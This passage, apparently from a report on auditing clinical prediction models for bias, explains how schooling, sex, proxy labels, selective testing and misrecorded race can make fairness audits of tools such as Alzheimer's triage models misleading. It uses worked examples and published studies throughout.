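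Education may also delay the symptoms themselves. Researchers think some people's brains can tolerate more damage before their thinking suffers. They call this cognitive reserve and associate it with longer schooling. Two patients with the same score may therefore have different amounts of disease.

A single cut-off therefore wrongly flags some people with little schooling and misses dementia in some highly educated people. Doctors have traditionally treated an MMSE score below 24 as a sign of possible dementia, but the median score among people with four years of schooling or fewer is below 24. In 2008, O'Bryant and colleagues tested the same cut-off on highly educated older adults, and it detected only 66% of those with dementia. Raising it to 27 increased the figure to 89%, but the share of people without dementia who were correctly ruled out fell from 99% to 91%.

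Hou and colleagues' Basic Model has both the MMSE score and years of education as inputs, so it can partly correct for schooling. In a logistic regression, the two appear as

log odds of progression = … − *b* × MMSE + *c* × education.

If *c* is positive, each additional year of schooling raises the MMSE score that corresponds to a given risk by *c* ÷ *b* points. Removing education from the inputs because it is a demographic characteristic would also remove this correction.

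But the correction is the same for every year of schooling, whereas Crum and colleagues' norms show that early years affect scores more than later ones. Median scores rise by seven points between the least-schooled group and those with nine years or more, where they are already close to the maximum. The Alzheimer's training set averaged 16.1 years of education with a standard deviation of 2.7, so it can't have included many people with fewer than nine. The model therefore learned its correction mostly from people whose scores vary little with schooling, and would apply it to less-schooled people, whose scores vary much more.

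### Sex and verbal memory

Women remember lists of words better than men do, on average, and the advantage persists into old age. This affects the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease because memory for words is one of the first abilities the disease damages. On the ADAS-11, another of the model's inputs, 22 of the 70 points come from recalling and recognizing words. A woman whose memory has declined may still score in the normal range, and a healthy man with a naturally poorer memory for words may score outside it.

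In 2019, Sundermann and colleagues applied separate norms for men and women to the word-list test scores of 985 participants in the study that Hou and colleagues used. About a tenth of the women moved from normal to impaired, and about a tenth of the men moved from impaired to normal. Biological markers of Alzheimer's disease generally supported the new classifications.

A woman whose impairment goes unnoticed isn't diagnosed with mild cognitive impairment, so she never reaches a triage model for patients with that diagnosis. An audit of the model can't count her as a missed case. The audit compares men with women who were ill enough to be diagnosed despite their advantage on the tests.

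This could also make a model look better for women than it is. *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* describes a model trained to detect the disease on brain scans from equal numbers of men and women. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy for people with and without the disease, was 88% for women and 79% for men. The researchers found no significant difference between the sexes in clinical test scores and ruled out disease severity as the cause. But if women keep up their scores for longer, they may have more brain damage than men with the same scores, which would make their disease easier to see on a scan. The researchers also found more variation between the men's brains, which is another possible explanation.

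The review *Sex differences in Alzheimer's disease* reports that models detect different shares of cases in men and women, particularly around the transition from normal cognition to mild cognitive impairment. A sex difference in verbal memory would matter most at this stage.

### Separate norms for each group

A group-adjusted norm compares a patient with healthy people of similar schooling, or of the same sex, instead of with everybody. The Alzheimer's study uses one. To enrol people with mild cognitive impairment, its original protocol required a score of 8 or less on a story-recall test from those with at least 16 years of education, 4 or less from those with 8 to 15 years, and 2 or less from those with fewer than 8. The protocol did not adjust these cutoffs for sex.

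An imaginary clinic shows what such norms can do. Its memory test has a standard deviation of 10. Patients with less schooling average 50 points if they don't need escalation and 35 if they do, and patients with more schooling score 4 points higher at the same level of disease. The clinic sees 1,000 patients from each group. Need is more common among those with more schooling, because they noticed their symptoms later and came to the clinic later. The clinic can escalate everyone who scores below 42.5, or it can raise the cut-off to 46.5 for patients with more schooling:

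| | Less schooling, cut-off 42.5 | More schooling, cut-off 42.5 | More schooling, cut-off 46.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in need | 300 | 500 | 500 |
| Patients escalated | 391 | 381 | 500 |
| In need but missed | 68 (23%) | 182 (36%) | 113 (23%) |
| Not in need but escalated | 159 (23%) | 63 (13%) | 113 (23%) |

With the shared cut-off, the escalation rates are 39% and 38%, and a contingency test gives *p* = 0.65. Yet this cut-off misses 36% of patients in need who have more schooling and 23% of those who have less. It also escalates healthy patients with less schooling almost twice as often as healthy patients with more. The two errors offset each other in the totals. With the adjusted cut-off, both error rates are the same in both groups, but the escalation rates are 39% and 50%, and an auditor looking for statistical parity would object. Hou and colleagues' non-significant result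 for education is compatible with either situation.

The case against adjustment is that a group's lower scores may partly reflect more disease. People with little schooling have a higher risk of dementia, so a norm that removes the whole difference in scores can hide real signs of disease. Also, if many people in a group have undiagnosed dementia, some will end up in the "healthy" sample and lower the score that counts as normal, so doctors will miss more cases in that group.

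Adjustment by race has a particularly poor record. In *Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models*, Liu, Garg and colleagues describe a kidney function formula that gave higher estimates for Black patients than for White patients, which delayed Black patients' referral for transplants. Years of schooling are a more direct measure than race of what affects cognitive test results, but the education provided in a year of school varied between schools, especially in segregated America.

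The evidence for adjustment is therefore strongest where a measure other than the test confirms it, as the biological markers did for sex-specific norms. An auditor could check a triage model in the same way, by comparing escalation rates between men and women, or between people with more and less schooling, who have the same amount of disease on a scan. Repeated testing is another option, because a fall from a patient's own earlier score depends less on schooling or sex than a single score does. Hou and colleagues use only first-visit data in their models, though they suggest adding later scores to improve the timing of predictions.

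### Audits by schooling, social status and sex

Moayedikia, Fin and Wiil (2025), in *Dual-Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Prognostication*, include education in their audit. Their system uses spinal fluid proteins, two cognitive measures and demographic details to estimate how severe a patient's impairment is, how it will develop, and how soon dementia will follow. They tested it on 1,957 people from American Alzheimer's centres:

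| | People | Correct ranking of who develops dementia sooner | Variation in initial severity explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less education | 699 | 80.8% | 30% |
| More education | 1,258 | 79.6% | 44% |
| Women | 1,005 | 81.6% | 38% |
| Men | 952 | 77.7% | 37% |
| Aged 70 or under | 923 | 83.0% | 40% |
| Over 70 | 1,034 | 76.0% | 36% |

An audit of ranking alone would have found almost no difference by education. The severity estimates, however, were noticeably worse for people with less education. Moayedikia and colleagues attribute this to cognitive reserve, but they didn't test that explanation. A simpler one is that severity may have varied less among people with less education. The share of variation a model explains depends on how much a group varies, so errors of the same size would then produce a lower figure. Comparing the average error in points would show whether this accounts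 for the difference.

The "less education" group averaged 12.5 years of schooling, about a high school education, so the audit can't show how the system works for people who left school at 12 or 14, for whom cognitive tests are most misleading.

In 2026, Liu and colleagues examined social status using the medical records of two cohorts from one Minnesota county, one of 3,041 people and the other of 19,572. They trained four types of model to predict dementia a year ahead. For each status group, they calculated a model's error as the average of the share of dementia cases it missed and the share of other people it wrongly flagged. Most of the models had higher error for people of lower status, but in the smaller cohort the result depended on sex. When they measured status by housing, one model's error was 38% for men of low status and 27% for men of higher status, but 28% for women of low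 status and 33% for women of higher status.

The result also depended on how they measured status. Only 12% of the people whom the housing measure classed as low-status were also low-status on a national index of neighbourhood deprivation. Liu and colleagues then tried to reduce the disparity by adding artificial low-status patients to the training data. When they defined low status by the housing measure, one model's relative gap in errors fell from 8% to 2% by that measure but rose from 8% to 25% by the national index. A hospital that corrected a model for one definition of disadvantage could make it worse for people disadvantaged in another way.

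Many of the differences that Liu and colleagues call significant are less certain than they appear. For one model, the error was 30% for people from less deprived neighbourhoods (95% interval 26% to 34%) and 33% for those from the most deprived ones (18% to 49%). The second interval contains the first estimate, so an ordinary test would not find a significant difference. They compared the groups with *t*-tests after resampling the data 1,000 times. They may have treated each resample as a new observation, which would explain the discrepancy. The small *p*-values would then reflect the number of resamples rather than the number of patients. That test set can have included only about 40 people from the most deprived neighbourhoods.

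Education and race can also affect who has the scans a model learns from. Korley and Adu Bonsu (2026), in *Timing of First Alzheimer's Neuroimaging*, followed 20,867 people without dementia at American Alzheimer's centres. After adjusting for age, impairment and other factors, they estimated that people with postgraduate education waited 37% less for their first MRI scan than people with a high-school education or less, and that Black participants waited 66% longer than White participants (interval 11% to 150%). An analysis without separate effects for each centre estimated that Black participants waited more than four times as long, so the direction of the difference is better established than its size. APOE4 had no clear effect on the wait.

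Hou and colleagues compare the demographics of their training and test sets, but both sets come only from patients who had the advanced measurements, fewer than half of the total. Comparing these patients with the other 591 would show whether education or race had already affected who was in the data.

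## Wrong labels and missing outcomes

An audit of error rates compares a model's decisions with a label, the recorded outcome treated as the right answer. If the label understates one group's need, the audit counts some of the model's misses in that group as correct decisions. A larger sample doesn't fix this, because the added records have the same flaw. The label may be a poor substitute for need, or it may be missing for patients the model didn't escalate.

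### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Many American health systems run programs that give patients with complex health problems extra nursing attention and appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial software to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

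The software gave each patient a risk score every year. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the program automatically. The hospital asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling their other patients above the 55th. The software used insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs, on the reasonable assumption that sicker patients cost more.

At the same score, Black patients were sicker than White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, and Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia. Yet the scores predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. Both findings can be true because Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than that of White patients with the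 same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors.

To estimate how many Black patients the program overlooked, they simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The share of flagged patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real program could fully achieve this, because it would have to predict illnesses that the simulation treated as known.

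A second experiment is more realistic. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on the same inputs and changed only the label:

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

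Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share.

Human review did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had enrolled people at random within each score level. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.83).

### What three audits would have found

An auditor could have reached opposite conclusions about this software depending on the comparison:

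| Audit | Result | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Contingency test on flags | About 4.5% of Black and 2.8% of White patients flagged | The software favours Black patients |
| Errors against cost | Similar costs at the same score | No bias against Black patients |
| Errors against illness | 4.8 and 3.8 chronic illnesses at the same score | The software is biased against Black patients |

The flag rates can be calculated from the published shares. Black patients accounted for 11.9% of the yearly records and 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile. With about 100,000 records, χ² is close to 98. Most patients appear more than once, which inflates the statistic, but a χ² half as large would still give a *p* far below 0.001.

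An audit of missed high-cost patients might also have suggested an advantage for Black patients. Their average costs were higher ($8,442 against $7,540), so a larger share of them probably had high costs. A model with calibrated scores tends to miss a smaller share of cases in the group where cases are more common. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that the software would also have passed a conventional validity check, because cost is easy to measure and the software predicted it well.

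Only the third audit compares the score with what the program was for. Obermeyer and colleagues could make this comparison because they had diagnoses and laboratory results as well as insurance claims. Even this audit may understate the bias, since it counts a chronic illness only after a doctor has diagnosed it.

### Repairing a label

The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the company on a label that combined health with cost. With the same inputs and training method, the new label cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

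A hospital that can't replace its label may do better with fewer inputs. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that extra information can improve a model's prediction of a proxy, such as cost, while worsening its prediction of the true outcome. In a linear model, this always happens when an input raises the predicted proxy but is associated with a lower true outcome among otherwise similar people. Suppose two patients have the same illnesses but one spent more on care last year. That patient will probably spend more next year too, but may not be sicker.

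They tested the idea on an artificial version of the hospital's data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of the real data to protect patients' privacy. Both of their models predicted cost. One used all 150 inputs, and the other used 128 measures of current health, leaving out past spending and demographics. However many places the program had, choosing patients with the smaller model enrolled more of those who would have at least three chronic illnesses the next year, and more Black patients.

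A developer deciding which inputs to drop needs some idea of how each relates to true need. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend collecting the true outcome for at least a subset of patients. A small sample may also be enough to choose between labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method that compared the three labels from the hospital study using 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. The method can only choose among recorded labels, though, and all of them may miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor.

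The label in Hou and colleagues' Alzheimer's framework may be flawed in this way, because doctors diagnose the disease partly from memory and thinking tests. If a highly educated patient keeps scoring well as the disease advances, the Basic Model predicts that the patient will stay stable, the doctors don't diagnose dementia, and the audit counts the prediction as correct.

### When untested patients count as healthy

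Many clinical models learn from test results, and their developers often record untested patients as not having the condition. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) points out that many sepsis models do this. If doctors test one group less often than equally ill patients in another, more of that group's sick patients enter the training data as healthy. A model may then learn to underestimate the group's risk, and doctors who follow it will test the group even less.

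A model can rank patients equally well in two groups even if doctors test one group less. Chang and colleagues proved that this will happen if the groups have the same mix of characteristics and the same risk at each combination of them. Gaps can appear when the groups differ in either respect. In either case, an audit against the recorded labels can mislead. When the model correctly flags an ill patient whom nobody tested, the audit counts a false alarm, so a model that works equally well for both groups may seem to raise more false alarms in the undertested one.

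Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, measured how unequal testing is in practice. They compared Black and White emergency patients of the same age and sex, with the same complaint and triage level, at a Michigan hospital and at the Boston hospital where nurses' urgency ratings differed by race:

| Test | White patients tested, Boston | Black patients tested, Boston | Difference in Boston | Difference in Michigan |
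|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% | 1.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Blood culture (for infection) | 10.3% | 9.5% | 0.9 points | 0.7 points |
| Troponin (for heart damage) | 17.2% | 19.3% | −2.1 points | −2.2 points |

The gaps are small and not all in the same direction. A label based on blood cultures might miss more infections in Black patients, while one based on troponin might miss more heart damage in White patients. The study had no information on why doctors ordered each test, so some of the differences may be medically justified. The triage level may itself be biased, but results were similar without matching on it.

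### Missed cases that leave no record

Once a triage model is in use, its own decisions determine which outcomes the hospital learns. Imagine two groups, E and F, with 1,000 patients each. In both groups, 200 patients need escalation and the model escalates 300, but it finds far fewer of the patients in need in group F. Only escalated patients have the definitive test:

| | Group E | Group F |
|---|---|---|
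| Patients in need who are escalated | 160 | 100 |
| Patients in need who are missed | 40 | 100 |
| True share missed | 20% | 50% |
| Recorded share missed, if no one else is ever tested | 0 of 160 (0%) | 0 of 100 (0%) |
| Recorded share missed, if later care finds 16 and 10 of them | 16 of 176 (9%) | 10 of 110 (9%) |

The model would pass an audit of either escalation rates or recorded shares of missed cases, because both are equal across the groups. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proves that the zero gap in the fourth row is unavoidable. If an auditor counts only people whom the model selected, the share it failed to select is always zero. In the last row, the shares match because doctors later diagnose 40% of the missed patients in group E but only 10% of those in group F.

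In the hospital's records, 53% of escalated patients in group E and 33% in group F turn out to be in need. This makes it look as though the model sends too many healthy people from group F for tests. If the hospital responded by raising group F's threshold, it would miss even more of that group's cases.

Medical statisticians call this verification bias, and prostate cancer screening is a well-known example. Doctors have usually offered biopsies only to men whose blood level of PSA, a protein, was above 4 nanograms per millilitre. Researchers led by Ian Thompson took biopsies from 2,950 men below that level and found cancer in 449 (15.2%), according to California Healthline's *Common Prostate Cancer Diagnostic Test Does Not Detect Some Tumors, Study Finds*. Ordinary screening records would have contained almost none of these cases. Not all of these men needed treatment, though, because many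 prostate cancers grow too slowly to cause harm.

### Looking for the missed cases

The most direct remedy is to give the definitive test to a random sample of non-escalated patients. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies*, show how to use the results. In their example, 100 of 500 people have an abnormal scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of them and find 50 cancers. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 people with normal scans and find 5 cancers. Among people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Scaling each result up to the whole group gives about 67 cancers among people with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal ones, so the scan detected only 57% of cancers.

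The corrected figure depends heavily on a few patients. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the estimate would have been 77%, rising to 87% with one cancer and 100% with none. The same problem affected a real PSA study of 6,691 men, only 705 of whom had a biopsy. PBS (2003) reported the study's finding that the test missed 82% of tumours in men under 60. Cronin and Vickers calculate that one more missed cancer among the younger men with the lowest PSA levels could have cut the test's AUROC in that age group from 0.86 to 0.78.

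Comparing groups takes many more tests. In the example of groups E and F, 5.7% of non-escalated patients in group E and 14.3% in group F are in need. To detect that difference with 80% power, the hospital would have to test about 190 non-escalated patients from each group. At the $4,000 per patient that Hou and colleagues assume for the advanced Alzheimer's tests, this would cost about $1.5 million. Most of the 380 patients would not benefit from the tests. If the model missed 60 patients in group F instead of 100, the hospital would have to test about 1,270 non-escalated patients from each group.

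Follow-up spares patients the extra tests because the hospital waits to see who becomes ill. This may take days for cardiac arrest and years for Alzheimer's disease. The same problem recurs if one group has less access to later care, so the hospital should examine everyone on the same schedule. The Alzheimer's study does this, so it has outcomes for participants who never had a scan.

An auditor can also predict the missing outcomes. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) describes a method that combines a small labeled sample with many unlabeled records, though it warns that small groups can affect its estimates of uncertainty. Outcomes known only for escalated patients are a harder case, because those patients differ from the rest. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* gives a formula for the resulting error when the auditor compares how common need is in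 two groups:

apparent gap = true gap + (*r*₁ε₁ − *r*₂ε₂).

Here *r* is the share of a group that the model doesn't escalate, and ε is the average error of the predictions for those patients. Suppose the auditor predicts 40 cases among the non-escalated patients in each group, which is right for group E but 60 too few for group F. Need would then appear to be 6 percentage points lower in group F, although it is equal in the two groups. The model would seem to miss 29% of group F's patients in need, when it actually misses 50%.

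Bounds avoid these guesses by giving the lowest and highest values that the records allow. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies what can be learned about the trade-off between fairness and accuracy when outcomes are recorded selectively. For a single model, any number of the 700 non-escalated patients in group F could be in need, so the share missed lies between 0% and 88% (700 of 800). If the auditor assumes that escalated patients are at least as likely to be in need as the others, the upper limit falls to 70%, the share of the group that the model doesn't escalate. That range is still too wide to be useful. Under the same assumption, though, the limit would be only 20% for a model that escalates 80% of every group, which is the share of all patients that the Alzheimer's model escalates.

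### The patients without scans

Hou and colleagues drew their test set only from participants who had the advanced measurements, so neither the accuracy results nor an audit of the test set covers the other 591. A hospital would use the framework on patients who haven't had scans, and those patients may differ from people researchers had already scanned.

Whether this matters depends on why participants had the tests. According to Pfohl and colleagues, if selection depends only on group membership or on the recorded inputs, the best possible model for each group stays accurate in the wider population. It may not stay accurate if selection in one group also depends on the outcome. Suppose 100 patients in that group have identical basic inputs and 40 of them will progress. If half of those 40 have the tests, but only a quarter of the other 60 do, the data will contain 20 patients who progress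 and 15 who don't. A model trained on these 35 patients would learn a risk of 57%, when the true risk is 40%. It would still appear perfectly calibrated on a test set drawn from the same 35. Pfohl and colleagues warn that nobody can detect this bias from the selected data without knowing how the selection worked.

In the Alzheimer's study, however, researchers could check part of this with existing data. The Triage Model needs only the nine basic inputs, so they could run it on the 591 participants and compare escalation rates by group. They could also check the Basic Model's predictions against who progressed, provided they retrained it on data that excluded the participants being tested. They couldn't tell whether scans would have improved the predictions for people who were never scanned.

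### Certainty and correctness

Because the Triage Model's training signal rewards certainty and not correctness, the framework can pass several audits even if the Basic Model is confidently wrong about one group. Imagine groups G and H, with 250 patients each. The Basic Model gives 50 patients in each group a 10% risk of progression, which is about right for group G but much too low for group H:

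| | Group G | Group H |
|---|---|---|
| Patients escalated | 200 of 250 | 200 of 250 |
| Non-escalated patients, all with a predicted risk of 10% | 50 | 50 |
| Of these, labeled as worth escalating | 0 | 0 |
| Of these, progress within two years | 3 (6%) | 25 (50%) |

A predicted risk of 10% is too certain for the tests to count as worthwhile, so the training signal labels all 100 of these patients as not worth escalating. The 25 in group H who progress get this label too, even if the Advanced Model would have raised their predicted risk to 90%.

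A contingency test on escalation gives *p* = 1. An auditor who calculates error rates using the training signal as the measure of need finds no missed patients in either group. The overall error rate may not reveal the problem either. If group H made up only 5% of non-escalated patients, the error rate among all non-escalated patients would be about 8%, the same as Hou and colleagues report. An auditor would find the problem only by comparing the Basic Model's predictions with actual progression, separately for each group. Hou and colleagues' results don't show whether anything like this happens in their framework.

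Since they know which of their training patients progressed, they could use a signal based on correctness instead:

gain in accuracy = |*y* − *p*(basic)| − |*y* − *p*(advanced)|,

where *y* is 1 if the patient progressed and 0 if not, and each *p* is a model's predicted probability. For a patient in group H who progresses and whose predicted risk rises from 10% to 90%, the gain is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, so the signal would count the tests as worthwhile.

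This signal is noisier because it scores each predicted probability against a single outcome. Suppose a patient's true risk is 25%, and the tests correctly lower the prediction from 50% to 25%. One in four such patients will still progress, and for them the better prediction will score worse. With enough patients these errors average out, but the Triage Model's training set included only 12 Black patients.

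## Audits in working hospitals and the rules behind them

Hou and colleagues tested their Alzheimer's model on data from a research study, whose staff examine every participant on a fixed schedule. A hospital that audits a triage model has to work with ordinary medical records and often with software it bought. Its doctors and nurses may also overrule the model, so an audit needs to cover more than the model's decisions.

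### How many hospitals check for bias

Most American hospitals that use predictive models say they check at least some of them for bias. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025) analyses their answers to an American Hospital Association survey. It is a report by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the federal certification program for health record software. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive models linked to their electronic records. Of these, 74% reported evaluating at least a few of their models for bias, and 57% reported evaluating all or most. Another 21% didn't know, which leaves about 5% that had evaluated none.

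In ONC's analysis, 73% of hospitals had evaluated at least some of their models for bias in 2023. This total includes 44% that had evaluated all or most of their models and 29% that had evaluated some or a few. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reported that only 44% of hospitals evaluated their models for bias, an often-quoted figure that matches ONC's share for all or most models. The share of hospitals doing any evaluation hardly changed between 2023 and 2024, but more of them evaluated most of their models.

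In 2024, 62% of hospitals in a larger system had evaluated all or most of their models for bias, compared with 31% of independent hospitals. Only about half of the hospitals ONC invited took part in the survey. ONC weighted the answers to correct for differences in size, ownership and similar characteristics, but hospitals more interested in the subject may still have been more likely to respond.

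The survey question gives equal false-positive rates across races as one example of a bias evaluation. Hospitals did not have to say which comparison they made, for which groups, or with how many patients. A hospital that ran one chi-square test on its flags could give the same answer as one that compared missed cases and reported confidence intervals.

Some published audits treat a non-significant result as reassurance. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*, a 2023 paper on a model for detecting sepsis, reported *p* above 0.05 for race and gender and concluded that the model had no statistically significant overall bias. It also compared prediction errors at two thresholds and found no increase for non-White, Hispanic or non-male patients. How reassuring these results are depends on how many patients with sepsis each group had.

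Other models reach hospitals with little evidence about bias. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* examined four common models for predicting hospital readmission, which had been available for more than a decade with limited or no evaluation for bias. Epic, a maker of health record software, sells a Deterioration Index that hundreds of hospitals have adopted. According to *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, Epic did not report how well the index worked by race, ethnicity, age or sex.

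### An audit at Stanford

An early audit at Stanford's hospital shows how much work comparing errors can take. In 2021 and 2022, its researchers examined two models that estimate a patient's risk of dying within about a year, one from Epic and one built at Stanford. The models were meant to choose patients for advance care planning, a conversation about the care they would want near the end of life.

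To avoid waiting a year for outcomes, the researchers asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within one year, or two years in primary care. If the doctor answered no, the patient counted as in need of the conversation. This made the doctors' judgement the standard for assessing the models. One of the two doctors who labelled the cancer patients sometimes looked at the Stanford model's flag before answering, which favours that model.

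Epic's model flagged about 28 of the 105 hospitalized cancer patients whom doctors considered at risk. Of those 105, 22 were Hispanic with their race recorded as "Other", and the model flagged only 2 of them and none of the 13 men. The audit found no difference by sex alone, so the result for these men appeared only when the researchers combined sex with race and ethnicity.

Fisher's exact test comparing 0 of 13 patients flagged with 28 of the other 92 gives *p* of about 0.02. This value isn't corrected for the many groups the researchers examined or for patients who appear in the data more than once. The researchers calculated their intervals by resampling the data, which fails here because every resample of 13 missed patients contains only missed patients, so the interval has no width. An exact 95% interval for the share flagged runs from 0% to 25%.

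The model's probabilities were also unusually low for these men. The doctors considered nine times as many of them at risk as the probabilities implied, compared with three times as many for all the cancer patients. Either the model underestimated their risk or the doctors overestimated it, and only data on later deaths could show which. The result justifies a larger audit of this group but is too uncertain to show how large the disparity is.

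The work took an average of 115 person-hours across the three departments, spread over 8 to 10 months. Doctors spent about 9 of those hours answering questions. Processing and analysing the data took 48 hours, and requesting answers and organizing chocolates as incentives took another 48. The researchers estimated that a repeat would take about 75 hours because they could reuse their code.

The audit lost about a quarter of the hospital cases for Epic's model and nearly half for Stanford's when linking the doctors' answers to the models' scores and the patients' demographic details. Of ten decision-makers who saw the results, eight named poor demographic data as a barrier to routine audits. All ten said that results for separate groups would affect whether they used a model.

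### An early-warning system in Canada

A more recent audit examined CHARTwatch, a model in daily use that predicts which patients on general medical wards will die or need intensive care. A Canadian hospital introduced it in late 2020 with a set procedure for responding to its alerts. The auditors compared the model's errors between groups, then compared care and outcomes before and after its introduction.

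CHARTwatch caught similar shares of the patients who deteriorated in every group the auditors measured. It raised more false alarms among the oldest patients, but the auditors found no meaningful difference by sex, homelessness or neighbourhood. Staff recorded vital signs more often in all groups after CHARTwatch was introduced.

The largest change was among homeless patients. The share with a new code status order, which records whether a patient wants resuscitation, rose from 2.7% to 27.5%, with no significant change among other patients. The auditors suggest that the set procedure led staff to have conversations they had previously missed. This is plausible, but the number of orders doesn't measure how well those conversations went or how closely the orders matched what the patients wanted.

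Deaths among patients not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6% overall, but the auditors found no significant change in any single group. They were unlikely to detect one because there were so few deaths. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting a fall of this size takes about 11,400 admissions before the system's introduction and as many after it. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* reports that CHARTwatch's main evaluation covered 13,649 general-medicine admissions in total. The fall may also have causes other than the system, since the hospital did not assign patients to it at random.

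### Missing and misrecorded race

The CHARTwatch auditors had no reliable record of patients' race, so they used the make-up of each patient's neighbourhood instead. Hospitals that do record race often get it wrong. The researchers at Stanford warned that the race in a patient's record often differs from the patient's own description.

Random recording errors make groups look more alike than they are. Suppose a model misses 10% of the patients in need in group J and 30% in group K. Of the patients recorded as J, 95% belong there, but only 65% of those recorded as K do. The audit would find that the model misses 11% of recorded J patients and 23% of recorded K patients, a gap of 12 points instead of 20. If recording errors are unrelated to the model's errors,

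observed gap = true gap × (*a* + *b* − 1),

where *a* and *b* are the shares of each recorded group who really belong to it.

Misrecorded race shrinks the observed gap and makes it harder to detect, so a non-significant result is even less reassuring. It can also let a model pass an equivalence test it should fail. With the same recording errors, a true gap of 8 points would look like 4.8, which is inside a 5-point margin. A larger sample would make the model more likely to pass, because the audit would measure the understated gap more precisely.

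Neighbourhood data usually make a difference between groups look even smaller. If 60% of patients from one type of area and 20% from another belong to a group, the observed gap between the areas is 40% of the true gap between the groups. Comparing neighbourhoods can still matter in its own right, because where people live affects their health and access to care, but it is a weak test for differences by race.

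Missing data can bias the comparison in either direction. People who rarely see a doctor may have no race on record and also little medical history for a model to use. Suppose 200 patients in one group need escalation, and the hospital has recorded race for half of them. If the model misses 10 of the 100 whose race is recorded and 30 of the 100 whose race is not, the audit will show a miss rate of 10% for the group when the true rate is 20%. The prior-authorization audit described earlier faced this risk because most of its cases had no usable record of race.

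A hospital can measure recording errors by asking a sample of patients how they describe themselves. It can then estimate *a* and *b* and divide the observed gap by *a* + *b* − 1. In the example, 12 ÷ 0.6 gives the true gap of 20 points. The correction removes the distortion, but it widens the confidence interval by at least the same factor as it increases the estimate. For missing records, the hospital could contact a sample of the affected patients to find out whether the model works less well for them.

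### What staff do with a flag

A model's flags affect patients only through what staff do next. Let *f* be the share of a group whom the model flags, *r* the share of flagged patients whom staff escalate, and *u* the share of unflagged patients whom staff escalate anyway. The group's final escalation rate is

*f* × *r* + (1 − *f*) × *u*.

Suppose a model flags 30% of each of two groups and staff escalate 5% of unflagged patients in both. If staff act on 90% of the flags in one group and 60% in the other, the final escalation rates are 30.5% and 21.5%. An audit of the flags would find no difference. Staff may have good reasons for the gap, for instance if more of the flagged patients in one group are already receiving the right treatment. An auditor therefore has to compare how staff respond to patients with similar needs.

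Human review can change a large share of an AI's decisions. Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, is testing AI-assisted prior authorization in six states. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that 84% were approved after human review. Reviewers thus approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. These figures don't show whether reviewers treated groups differently, but an audit of the AI's output alone would have examined very different decisions from the ones patients received.

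The CHARTwatch auditors had no data on how individual clinicians reacted to alerts, but they found that prescriptions of glucocorticoids, a type of steroid, rose significantly in some groups, including men and patients from better-off areas. As with APOE4 and gender in the Alzheimer's table, only a direct comparison between groups could show whether the changes differed.

Staff also respond when a model gives no answer. In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, who diagnosed and chose treatments for cases drawn from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician saw three cases without AI and then six with AI predictions for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease as possible causes. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians either to see every prediction or to have the predictions most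 likely to mislead them replaced by a message that the model was deferring to them.

Hiding the bad predictions mostly protected accuracy. For the diagnoses the model tended to get wrong, clinicians were right 66% of the time without AI, 56% when they saw its predictions and 64% when it abstained. But the kind of mistake changed. Clinicians who knew the model had abstained missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments than without AI, but gave fewer unnecessary treatments. They may have taken the abstention as a sign that there was little to find.

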